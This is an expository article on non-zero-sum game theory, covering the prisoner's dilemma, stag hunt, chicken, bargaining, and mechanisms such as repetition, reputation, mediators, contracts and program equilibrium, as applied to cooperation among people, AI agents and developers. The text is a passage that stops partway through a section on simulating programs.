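# Non-zero-sum game theory as a model of cooperation between humans, AI systems and AI developers

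## When can both sides gain, and why do they often fail to?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the total payoff depends on what the players do, so they can gain together or lose together. Economists and political scientists have used non-zero-sum games since the 1950s to study trade, arms control and war. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now use them to study how AI systems deal with each other and with people, and how the companies and governments that build AI behave towards their rivals.

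A game has players, who may be people, firms, states or computer programs, and each player has a set of actions to choose from. Every combination of the players' actions leads to an outcome. A player's payoff is a number that ranks how well an outcome meets that player's aims. These aims can be greedy or generous. For example, a parent who wants a child to win at cards has a high payoff when the child wins. Game theorists can therefore assume that players pursue their payoffs without assuming that players are selfish.

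### From pure conflict to shared goals

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), used Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty to show how far two players' interests can agree. The two men ride separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they do not, the game is zero-sum. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, their interests coincide completely, and their only difficulty is guessing what the other will guess. If both gain by meeting and lose by missing each other, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, Schelling called it a mixed-motive game, because the players are both partners and rivals.

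Schelling also gave a test for classifying any two-player game, which starts by plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. If the players prefer opposite outcomes in every pair, the game is pure conflict. If they prefer the same outcome in every pair, it is pure common interest. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of each kind. "Non-zero-sum" covers both mixed-motive games and games of pure common interest.

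The idea that a conflict can itself be non-zero-sum was less obvious than it now looks. Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told him he had not understood it until he read Schelling's book. Strachey had known that enemies may share some interests, but he had thought of those interests as separate from the conflict. Schelling thought the two were inseparable even in most wars, because both sides usually prefer some outcomes to mutual ruin. The exception is a war of complete extermination, which is pure conflict.

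In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) say they believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world. They point to a catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players have two actions each. If each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by joining forces, if only against the third. However, a count of possible games doesn't show how often each one arises in life.

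### The prisoner's dilemma

A simple two-player game shows most of what makes joint gains hard to achieve. A player cooperates by taking an action that helps the group but lowers their own payoff, and defects by not taking it. Each player starts with 1, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. In the matrix below, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

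| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it is best for you whatever the other player does. The same holds for the other player, so you both defect and get 1 each, although you could both have got 2 by cooperating.

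In the prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to defect, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game and in early 1950 had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to understand. A game with the same structure and any number of players is called a social dilemma.

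A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. A player who switched to cooperating alone would fall from 1 to 0. John Nash published the concept in 1950, and Giocoli (2017) stresses in *Nash Equilibrium* that his definition covered any number of players and dropped the restriction to zero-sum games. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, because both players rise from 1 to 2. Moving from mutual defection to the cell where you defect and the other player cooperates is not, because the other player drops from 1 to 0, even though the total rises from 2 to 3.

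An equilibrium can be stable even when another outcome would be better for everyone. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where one player can gain only if the other loses.

The matrix also shows when joint gains exist. If cooperating reduces a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other's by *b*, mutual cooperation adds *b* − *c* to each player's payoff, so both gain only if *b* is larger than *c*. Here *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. If *b* were only 0.5, mutual cooperation would leave each player with 0.5, compared with 1 from mutual defection. The players would then be right not to cooperate, although the game would still be non-zero-sum because the total payoff would vary from cell to cell. "Non-zero-sum" means only that joint gains or joint losses are possible. It doesn't guarantee that cooperating produces a gain, or that players will achieve the gains available to them.

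### The stag hunt

People can also miss a joint gain when nobody is tempted to cheat. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if each keeps to his post, though any of them can catch a hare alone. In his version, two hunters who both hunt stag get a payoff of 4 each, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0.

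Neither action is dominant here, because each player does best by matching the other. If your partner hunts stag, for example, you get 4 by hunting stag and only 3 by hunting hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria, and the first is better for both players. They may fail to reach it because neither can be sure the other will hunt stag. If your partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare yields 3 for certain, so hunting stag is worth it only if *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the odds are even expects 2 from hunting stag, so hunting hare is the sensible choice.

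The 75% threshold is harder to meet as the hunting party grows. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot. Suppose the hunt fails if a single hunter leaves, and each hunter is 99% reliable, independently of the rest. In a party of 29, each hunter has 28 partners, and the chance that all of them stay is just over 75%. In a party of 30, the chance falls just below 75%, so thirty very reliable people may all hunt hares instead.

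Distrust can lead to a war that neither side wants. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's economics prize, gives an example with two countries. Mutual peace is worth 4 to each and mutual war 2. A country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3, and the neighbour gets 0. Neither country would gain by attacking a neighbour it knew to be peaceful. But by the calculation above, a country should stay peaceful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Schelling thought that well-informed, rational players would settle on peace in such a game, though some game theorists disagree. He also thought a little nervousness could spread until peace broke down, and compared this to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Each would rather the burglar just left, but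 each fears that the other is about to shoot.

### Chicken, and the problem of dividing a gain

In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest swapped, so mutual defection gives 0 and cooperating alone gives 1. The table shows one player's payoffs in the three games, with swerving and hunting stag as the cooperative actions.

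| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Now each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. If they can't settle who swerves, a third equilibrium remains, in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, each goes straight half the time, they crash one time in four, and each averages 1.5, less than the 2 each would get if both swerved.

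The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats a border dispute between two mobilising armies as a game of chicken and concludes that improving the loser's payoff can matter as much as limiting the winner's gain. If the payoff for yielding alone rises from 1 to 1.5 in the table, each driver goes straight only 40% of the time, and crashes fall from 25% to 16%.

Chicken is a crude picture of the wider problem of how to share a gain that both sides want. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests AI language models on economic games, including a simple version of this problem that Nash devised. Two players each demand a share of 100 tokens without consulting each other. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. A 50-50 split is a Nash equilibrium, but so is 90-10, because the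 player with 10 would get nothing by asking for more. Players who both want a deal can therefore still disagree about how to split the tokens.

The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails, and it shapes the deal even when bargaining succeeds. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) argued from a few assumptions about rational, equally skilled bargainers that they should choose the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill ends up 12 better off and Jack 5. Both gain only because they value the goods differently, since the trade creates no new goods.

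Under this rule, two sides dividing the 100 tokens, each worth one unit of payoff, get 50 each if both would get nothing when talks fail. If one side can fall back on 40 and the other on nothing, only 60 tokens are left to divide. Each side gets half of those, so the final split is 70 and 30. A better fallback gets a side more even if it never uses it. Making the other side's fallback worse has the same effect: a side with a fallback of 0 that can credibly threaten to leave the other at −40 also gets 70. A deal can therefore benefit both sides, compared with no deal, and still rest on one side's power to hurt the other. Nash extended his theory to cover threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*.

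### Temptation, distrust and dispute over shares

Players in these games miss joint gains for three different reasons, which call for different remedies. In the stag hunt, the only obstacle is distrust, so guaranteeing each player that the other will cooperate is enough. The same guarantee does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is sure of the other's cooperation still earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Removing this temptation requires changing the payoffs, for instance through repeated dealings or enforceable contracts. In the division of the tokens, the players may trust each other to keep any bargain but still fail to reach one, because each holds out for a better share.

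In practice the causes mix, and distrust can matter even in a game that seems to involve only temptation. Experimenters pay people in money, but people also care about other things. Suppose someone playing for the sums in the first matrix values mutual cooperation at 2 points more than the cash. Their true payoff for it is 4, so defecting is no longer dominant, and they will cooperate if they are more than 50% sure that the other player will. They are in a stag hunt, even though the cash payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

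Studies conflict on whether cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends more on the risk of cooperating alone or on the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Risk best explained how cooperation rates varied across games played once, while temptation best explained the variation across games with a fixed number of rounds. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) reports an experiment on one-shot games that varied these factors independently. In that experiment, temptation had the largest effect and risk had no significant effect. Temptation also worked indirectly, by making people expect less cooperation from the other player. The experiment is better placed to show causes, since pooled studies can differ in many ways besides their payoffs, but it is a single experiment, while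 Mengel drew on 96 studies. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, still described knowledge of the question as incomplete.

States trying to cooperate usually first dispute how to share the gains, and then face the temptation to cheat. Political scientists spent years asking whether a given problem, such as arms control or tariffs, was a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that this was the wrong question. There are many ways to write any treaty, and the parties rank them differently, so they must first bargain over terms and then keep each other from cheating on them. Bargaining is difficult because neither side knows the least the other would accept, and both have reason to bluff. If a deal will bind for a long time,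 each side also has more reason to hold out for good terms. Fearon also complained that two-by-two games leave the hard part, deciding what the parties want, to whoever draws the matrix.

Recent work on AI risk runs into the same difficulty. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks by the simple games that might describe them. The model classified 604 as involving real strategic interaction between several parties and matched each of those to three games on average. The researchers had asked for every plausible match, which raises the average. Still, calling a situation "a prisoner's dilemma" is a claim about what the parties want, and that claim needs its own evidence.

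### How the idea entered AI research

For decades the famous results in game-playing AI came mostly from zero-sum games, such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. One technical reason is that in a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that maximizes a player's worst-case result is also an equilibrium strategy. It guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and efficient algorithms can compute it for games of manageable size. A mixed-motive game may have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and a program that plays its part in one does badly if its partner is playing another.

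Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, argued that this focus on pure conflict had left a gap, because a program cannot learn to cooperate in a game that offers nothing to cooperate on. By their rough count, when machine learning papers cited work on several interacting agents, about 10–15% of those citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. They proposed a field called "cooperative AI" to study how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare, and organised it around four capabilities.

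The simple games show how each capability helps. *Understanding* means predicting what others will do and knowing what they want. Two researchers may fail to team up because one does not know which of two problems the other prefers, even though the first would happily work on either. *Communication* helps in the stag hunt, where "I will hunt stag" is believable because, if the partner believes it, the speaker wants to follow through. It helps less in chicken, where a driver who hears "I will go straight" may pretend not to have heard. A player in chicken needs *commitment*, a step that binds the player to a later action so that others can rely on it. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does would also solve the prisoner's dilemma. *Institutions*, from informal customs to courts, can change the game. For example, a fine of more than 1 for each defection would make cooperating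 the dominant action in the first matrix.

Dafoe and colleagues warned that the same abilities can be used to cause harm. The driver who commits to going straight avoids a crash by coercing the other driver, and players who cooperate well can do so at the expense of outsiders.

*Mixed Motive Settings*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course for newcomers, explains that the field now concentrates on mixed motives because most real interactions involve them, and because companies already have commercial reasons to make AI systems work well together when their goals coincide. In response to the objection that developers could simply build friendly agents, it argues that they also have reason to build agents that bargain shrewdly and resist exploitation, since such agents can be profitable.

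Alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals match those of the people it affects or serves, is a separate problem from cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment research as working on a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that acts for them, and cooperative AI as working mainly on a "horizontal" one, between parties whose interests each count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Even if two AI assistants each serve their own user perfectly, when one user is selling a house and the other wants to buy it, the assistants still have to agree on a price.

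## What makes cooperation pay for a self-interested player?

A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is unreliable, because whoever makes it still gains by breaking it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists some common remedies that fail for this reason: letting the players talk beforehand without binding themselves, letting one player commit to an action before the other moves, and having an outsider recommend an action to each. Defecting remains the dominant action in all these cases.

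They then study four changes to the game that can lead even self-interested players to cooperate. Players can meet repeatedly, carry a reputation from one partner to the next, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that transfers payoff between them. The payoffs below come from the first matrix: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0.

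### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose that after each round, the same two players play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. They can then base their choices on earlier rounds, which biologists and economists call direct reciprocity. Under the harshest such strategy, grim trigger, a player cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever.

If your partner plays grim trigger and you defect today, you get 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. Your partner then defects in every later round, so the best you can do is defect too and get 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1 per round. The chance of a second round is δ, the chance of a third is δ², and so on, so the expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if this number is at least 1, which means that δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, for example,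 you gain 1 by defecting today and expect to lose 9 in later rounds.

The threshold rises with the payoff for defecting alone. If a lone defector got 3.5, the gain from defecting would be 1.5 and δ would have to be at least 0.6. The threat of permanent punishment is also believable, because once punishment starts, each player expects the other to defect, and the best reply to that is to defect too.

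A known last round removes this incentive to cooperate. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can punish what the other does in it, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens, defecting in round 99 brings no extra punishment, so they defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how some philosophers have extended the argument. A shopkeeper cannot make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years, so his dealings with any customer have an upper limit. By backward induction from that limit, the two should cheat each other from the first sale. The encyclopedia replies that this argument assumes they know far too much. They would have to work out the exact day on which future trade becomes too unlikely to matter, and each would have to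 know that the other had made the same calculation. A player who sees even a slight chance that the other is not reasoning this way may do better by cooperating for most of the game.

Experiments partly support the argument. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reviews one study of the prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated significantly more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed. Another study, in which groups paid into a common pool, found no such difference in average contributions, but contributions fell more steeply from the first round to the last when players knew which round was last.

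### Tit-for-tat

Under grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out which strategies do well against a variety of opponents. He used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and each played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The eight entries that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

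Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament, this time without telling entrants how long the matches would last. Tit-for-tat finished ahead of 62 rivals. It can't outscore an opponent within a match, because it defects only after its opponent has, but it had the highest average score because it reached mutual cooperation with many different partners. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, returning to cooperation at once, not trying to beat its partner, and being simple enough for others to understand.

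Later work has qualified this lesson. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the 63 entries running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays, and a similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%, so tit-for-tat's original win was partly luck. It also depended partly on the other entries. Many entrants knew how well tit-for-tat had done and wrote programs that would cooperate with it, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When the researchers added 209 newer strategies, programs tuned by automated search took eight of the top ten places. These cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. Borufsen's program, now the best of the original entries, came sixteenth.

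Mistakes are a more basic problem for tit-for-tat. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other copies the defection while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then copies that defection, and they keep taking turns exploiting each other, averaging 1.5 each per round. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. However rare the accidents are, all four outcomes come up equally often in a long enough game, and each player averages (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5, the same as if both chose by tossing a coin. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%.

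One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Too much forgiveness invites exploitation, and with the payoffs used here the limit is one-half. If you forgive half of all defections, someone who always defects against you gets 3 half the time and 1 half the time. That averages 2, the same as they would get by cooperating. If you forgive more than half, always defecting beats cooperating. A general formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Molander gives the same limit. Forgiveness helps only while mistakes are fairly rare. If half of all moves were accidents, a partner's last move would carry no information and the best reply would be to defect.

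### Too many equilibria

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are two of many ways to sustain an outcome in a repeated game. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In the prisoner's dilemma, you can guarantee at least 1 per round by defecting. If some pattern of play gives both players an average of more than 1 per round, then according to the theorem, an equilibrium with those average payoffs exists when δ is close enough to 1.

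Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose two players both cooperate in two rounds out of every three, and in the third the first player defects while the second cooperates. The first averages 2.33 per round and the second 1.33. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, a patient second player will accept the pattern, because 1.33 is better than the 1 from mutual defection. Players in a repeated game can therefore still dispute how to share the gains from cooperation. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, for any δ, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with someone who always defects.

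Repetition thus makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A game with only two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting, shows why. At δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, and your expected total payoffs are as follows.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play grim trigger** | 10 | 4 |
| **You always defect** | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt, so the better choice depends on how much you trust your partner. Here grim trigger is better if you think there is at least a 25% chance that your partner will play it too. In general, the required probability is (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 1/2, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, you would have to be certain that your partner will play grim trigger. The required probability falls to 50% at δ = 2/3 and to about 11% at δ = 0.9.

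This account fits people's behaviour better than a test of whether cooperation is an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants, who each played a series of repeated games. By the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49% did when it was. When it was an equilibrium, the rate ranged from 0% to 87%, depending on the payoffs and δ. It averaged 56% when cooperating was also the better choice for someone who thought their partner was equally likely to cooperate or defect, and rose to 63% by the fifteenth game. Cooperation became common only where it was worthwhile even for quite distrustful players.

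The effect of δ also depends on experience. For one set of payoffs, the researchers estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth.

### Reputation among strangers

Direct reciprocity fails when partners keep changing, as in a large market, because the person you cheat may never meet you again. Under indirect reciprocity, other people punish you instead. Suppose you get a new partner in every round, each partner can see your record, and everyone defects against known defectors. The calculation is then the same as before, except that δ is now the chance of playing again with anybody. Defecting gains you 1 today and loses you 1 in every later round, so cooperating is in your interest if δ is at least 1/2.

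The threat of a bad reputation deters defection only if other players find out. If each defection becomes known with probability *q*, the expected loss from defecting shrinks in proportion to *q*, and the minimum δ that sustains cooperation rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + *q*). It is 2/3 if half of all defections become known and 0.8 if a quarter do. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) models two gaps in what players know. In one, nobody sees an action, so the player's reputation doesn't change. In the other, a player sometimes cannot look up a partner's reputation. Both gaps make it hard to tell who is free-riding.

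A second problem is that somebody has to punish defectors. Suppose you have a good name, δ is 0.8, and you meet a known defector who will probably defect again. By defecting you get 1 instead of 0. But if others judge you only by what you did, you now look like a defector yourself, and if the bad name sticks, you expect to lose 1 in each of four later rounds. You are better off cooperating with the defector, who then gets 3. If everyone reasons like this, defectors go unpunished and nobody has a reason to avoid a bad name. Game theorists call players who don't punish defectors second-order free riders, because they leave the punishing to others.

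The solution is to judge actions in context. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) contrasts image scoring, where cooperating always improves your reputation and defecting always harms it, with rules that allow justified punishment. Under those rules, you keep your good reputation if you defect against someone in bad standing. In the example above, you could then defect against the cheat and get 1 instead of 0 without losing anything later.

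Few reputation rules keep cooperation stable. In the model that Ohtsuki and Iwasa studied in 2004, a player's new reputation depends on what the player did, the player's previous reputation, and the recipient's reputation. Each has two possible values, which gives eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging them. A player's choice of action depends only on the two reputations, which gives four situations and 2⁴ = 16 ways of acting. As *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) explains, only eight of the 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations keep cooperation stable against players who start to act differently. Researchers call these the "leading eight".

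Such rules demand a lot of information. To know whether your partner's last defection was justified, you need to know the standing of the person they defected against, which depends on that person's own past dealings, and so on. Experiments suggest that people often don't use all this information. According to Tewolde and colleagues, rules based only on what a person did describe human behaviour better than rules based on both the action and the reason for it. Judging others also takes effort, and people who avoid the effort can exploit those who make it. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) analyses the conditions under which cooperation survives despite this problem.

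### Handing the decision to a mediator

Mediation can work even when the game is played only once. A mediator is a third party that can act on a player's behalf, so each player has the added option of delegating. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but will defect for the delegating player if only one does. The table shows your payoff in each case.

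| | Other delegates | Other cooperates without delegating | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **You cooperate without delegating** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first and last rows show that delegating is never worse than defecting. It gives you 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates, and the same payoff as defecting otherwise. A player who delegates doesn't risk cooperating alone, the risk that makes the stag hunt hard, and anyone who tries to exploit that player is met with defection.

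This works because the punishment, defecting against a defector, doesn't hurt the delegating player. In other games it can. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) describes diners who all book restaurants at once. If one diner books for himself, a mediator that punishes him sends everyone else to his restaurant, which spoils the evening for them all. The paper's alternative mediator changes bookings only if no delegating diner ends up worse off.

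The mediator's aims also matter. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), devised a lopsided prisoner's dilemma in which the highest total payoff requires one player to make a sacrifice. A mediator that maximised the total imposed the sacrifice every time, so that player did better by not delegating, and the learning programs ended up defecting on each other. A second mediator, which had to keep delegating worthwhile for each player, gave up part of the possible total but achieved far more cooperation. Under the best plan of this kind, the mediator demands the sacrifice only half the time, which is the most the player will accept.

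### Paying each other to cooperate

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator an amount *t*. A lone defector then gets 3 − *t*, and the cooperator gets *t* instead of 0. Their combined payoff is still 3 because the payment is a transfer between the players.

If the other player cooperates, you get 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting, so cooperating is better if *t* is more than 1. If the other player defects, you get *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so again cooperating is better if *t* is more than 1. Any payment above 1 therefore makes cooperating the dominant action. With a payment of 1.5, your payoffs are these:

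| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **You defect** | 1.5 | 1 |

Both players cooperate, and neither has to pay. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer work through the same game in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), with 2 subtracted from every payoff and a payment of 1. At that amount, cooperating and defecting give a player the same payoff, which confirms that 1 is the threshold.

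Once the contract is in force, a player doesn't need to trust the other, remember past dealings or expect future ones. But how the contract is made matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that players who each promise payments without needing the other's agreement will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore let players build up their promises in small steps, or require everyone to accept a contract before it takes effect. Players must also be able to transfer value to each other through payments. Someone who gives up a family heirloom, for example, may lose far more than the recipient gains.

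### What the four have in common

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game that is played once, with any number of players and a finite set of actions. If every player prefers some outcome to one of the game's Nash equilibria, a mediator or a contract lets the players reach that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation do too, if δ is high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and the preferred outcome is mutual cooperation.

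Each proof works the same way. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the old equilibrium. Players are willing to carry out this threat because no one gains by departing from the old equilibrium alone. When cooperation relies on reputation, however, the full result requires players to see their partners' records, the records of those partners' earlier partners, and so on. If players can see only what their own partners did, cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

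The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but it doesn't rule out bad ones. Under all four mechanisms, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and turn down any contract on offer. If your partner always defects, your best response is to defect too. If your partner won't delegate, the mediator defects for you and you get 1, as you would have anyway. If your partner won't sign, your own signature has no effect.

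The bad equilibrium is harder to escape under some mechanisms than others. In the repeated game at δ = 0.8, offering cooperation to someone who always defects gives you a payoff of 4 instead of 5. Delegating to the mediator, or signing a contract that binds only if both sign, doesn't lower your payoff even if the other player refuses. This difference may partly explain why the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated more under mediators and contracts than under repetition or reputation.

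### What each mechanism needs

Repetition can sustain cooperation only if each player sees what the other did, accurately enough for a forgiving strategy to cope with the errors, and expects enough future dealings for the threat of punishment to deter defection. It requires no outside enforcer, so it is useful where no authority stands above the players, as between states.

Reputation also works only if a player's record stays attached to that player. Someone who can return under a new name gains 1 by defecting and loses nothing later. The others could treat every newcomer as a defector, but then honest newcomers would get 1 instead of 2. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of large populations and stresses that how much cooperation is possible depends on who deals with whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments they can use.

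A mediator removes the need for memory but requires the players to trust a third party. They must believe that it will follow its announced plan, and it must control the actions of those who delegate to it. If it secretly favoured one side, it could cooperate for one player and defect for the other, giving the first player 0 and the second 3.

Contracts need an enforcer who can establish who defected and make the defector pay. In the last table, a lone defector keeps 1.5 after paying, but 3 if they get away without paying. Without a court, or something that does a court's job, the contract is only another promise, and the players are back in the original dilemma.

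## Can AI agents cooperate by reading each other's code?

Two parties can rely on a contract only if someone can enforce it, and on a mediator only if they both trust it. An AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little step-by-step direction) can make a promise believable in another way, because it decides by running a program. Unlike a human mind, that program can be published by its owner, run by other parties to see what it would do, and copied exactly by anyone who has it.

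*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each to spend. Both value a dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. In units of $10,000, each fund gets 4 if both pay for climate work and 3 if both clean streets. If only one cleans streets, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. These are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the earlier matrix (2, 1, 3 and 0) with 2 added to each. Each fund therefore cleans its own streets, although each would prefer that they both pay for climate work. But if AI systems with public code manage the funds, each system can make its donation depend on the other's code.

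### Cooperating with an exact copy

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. If you submit one that behaves differently, the other player's program defects, so you get at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, even though they play only once and no court can enforce an agreement. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such pairs in 2004 under the name program equilibrium, though others had described the same program in the 1980s.

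But even tiny differences in wording prevent this cooperation. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld said that an extra space in one program would be enough (Filan, 2026). Two companies that write their agents separately would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

They would also have to agree on which deal to write into it, because comparing texts, like repeated play, can sustain unfair deals as well as fair ones. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates, the other cooperates 60% of the time, and each program defects if the other player submits anything other than the agreed program. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4.

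An agent may also have to decide whether to cooperate with a near-copy of itself when neither can read the other's code. This could happen often, because many people may use the same AI system to act for them. Suppose you expect a near-copy to make the same choice as you with probability *r*. If you cooperate, your expected payoff is 2*r*. If you defect, it is *r* + 3(1 − *r*), or 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating looks better if *r* is above 3/4.

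Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what you would expect to happen given that you took it, recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory, which counts only what your action causes, recommends defecting, because your choice doesn't cause the other agent's choice. Program equilibrium avoids this dispute, because the owners choose the programs and each owner would do worse by switching to a different program.

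### Simulating the other program

A less fragile program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious design runs the other program and copies its choice. But if both players submit this design, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a small change. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

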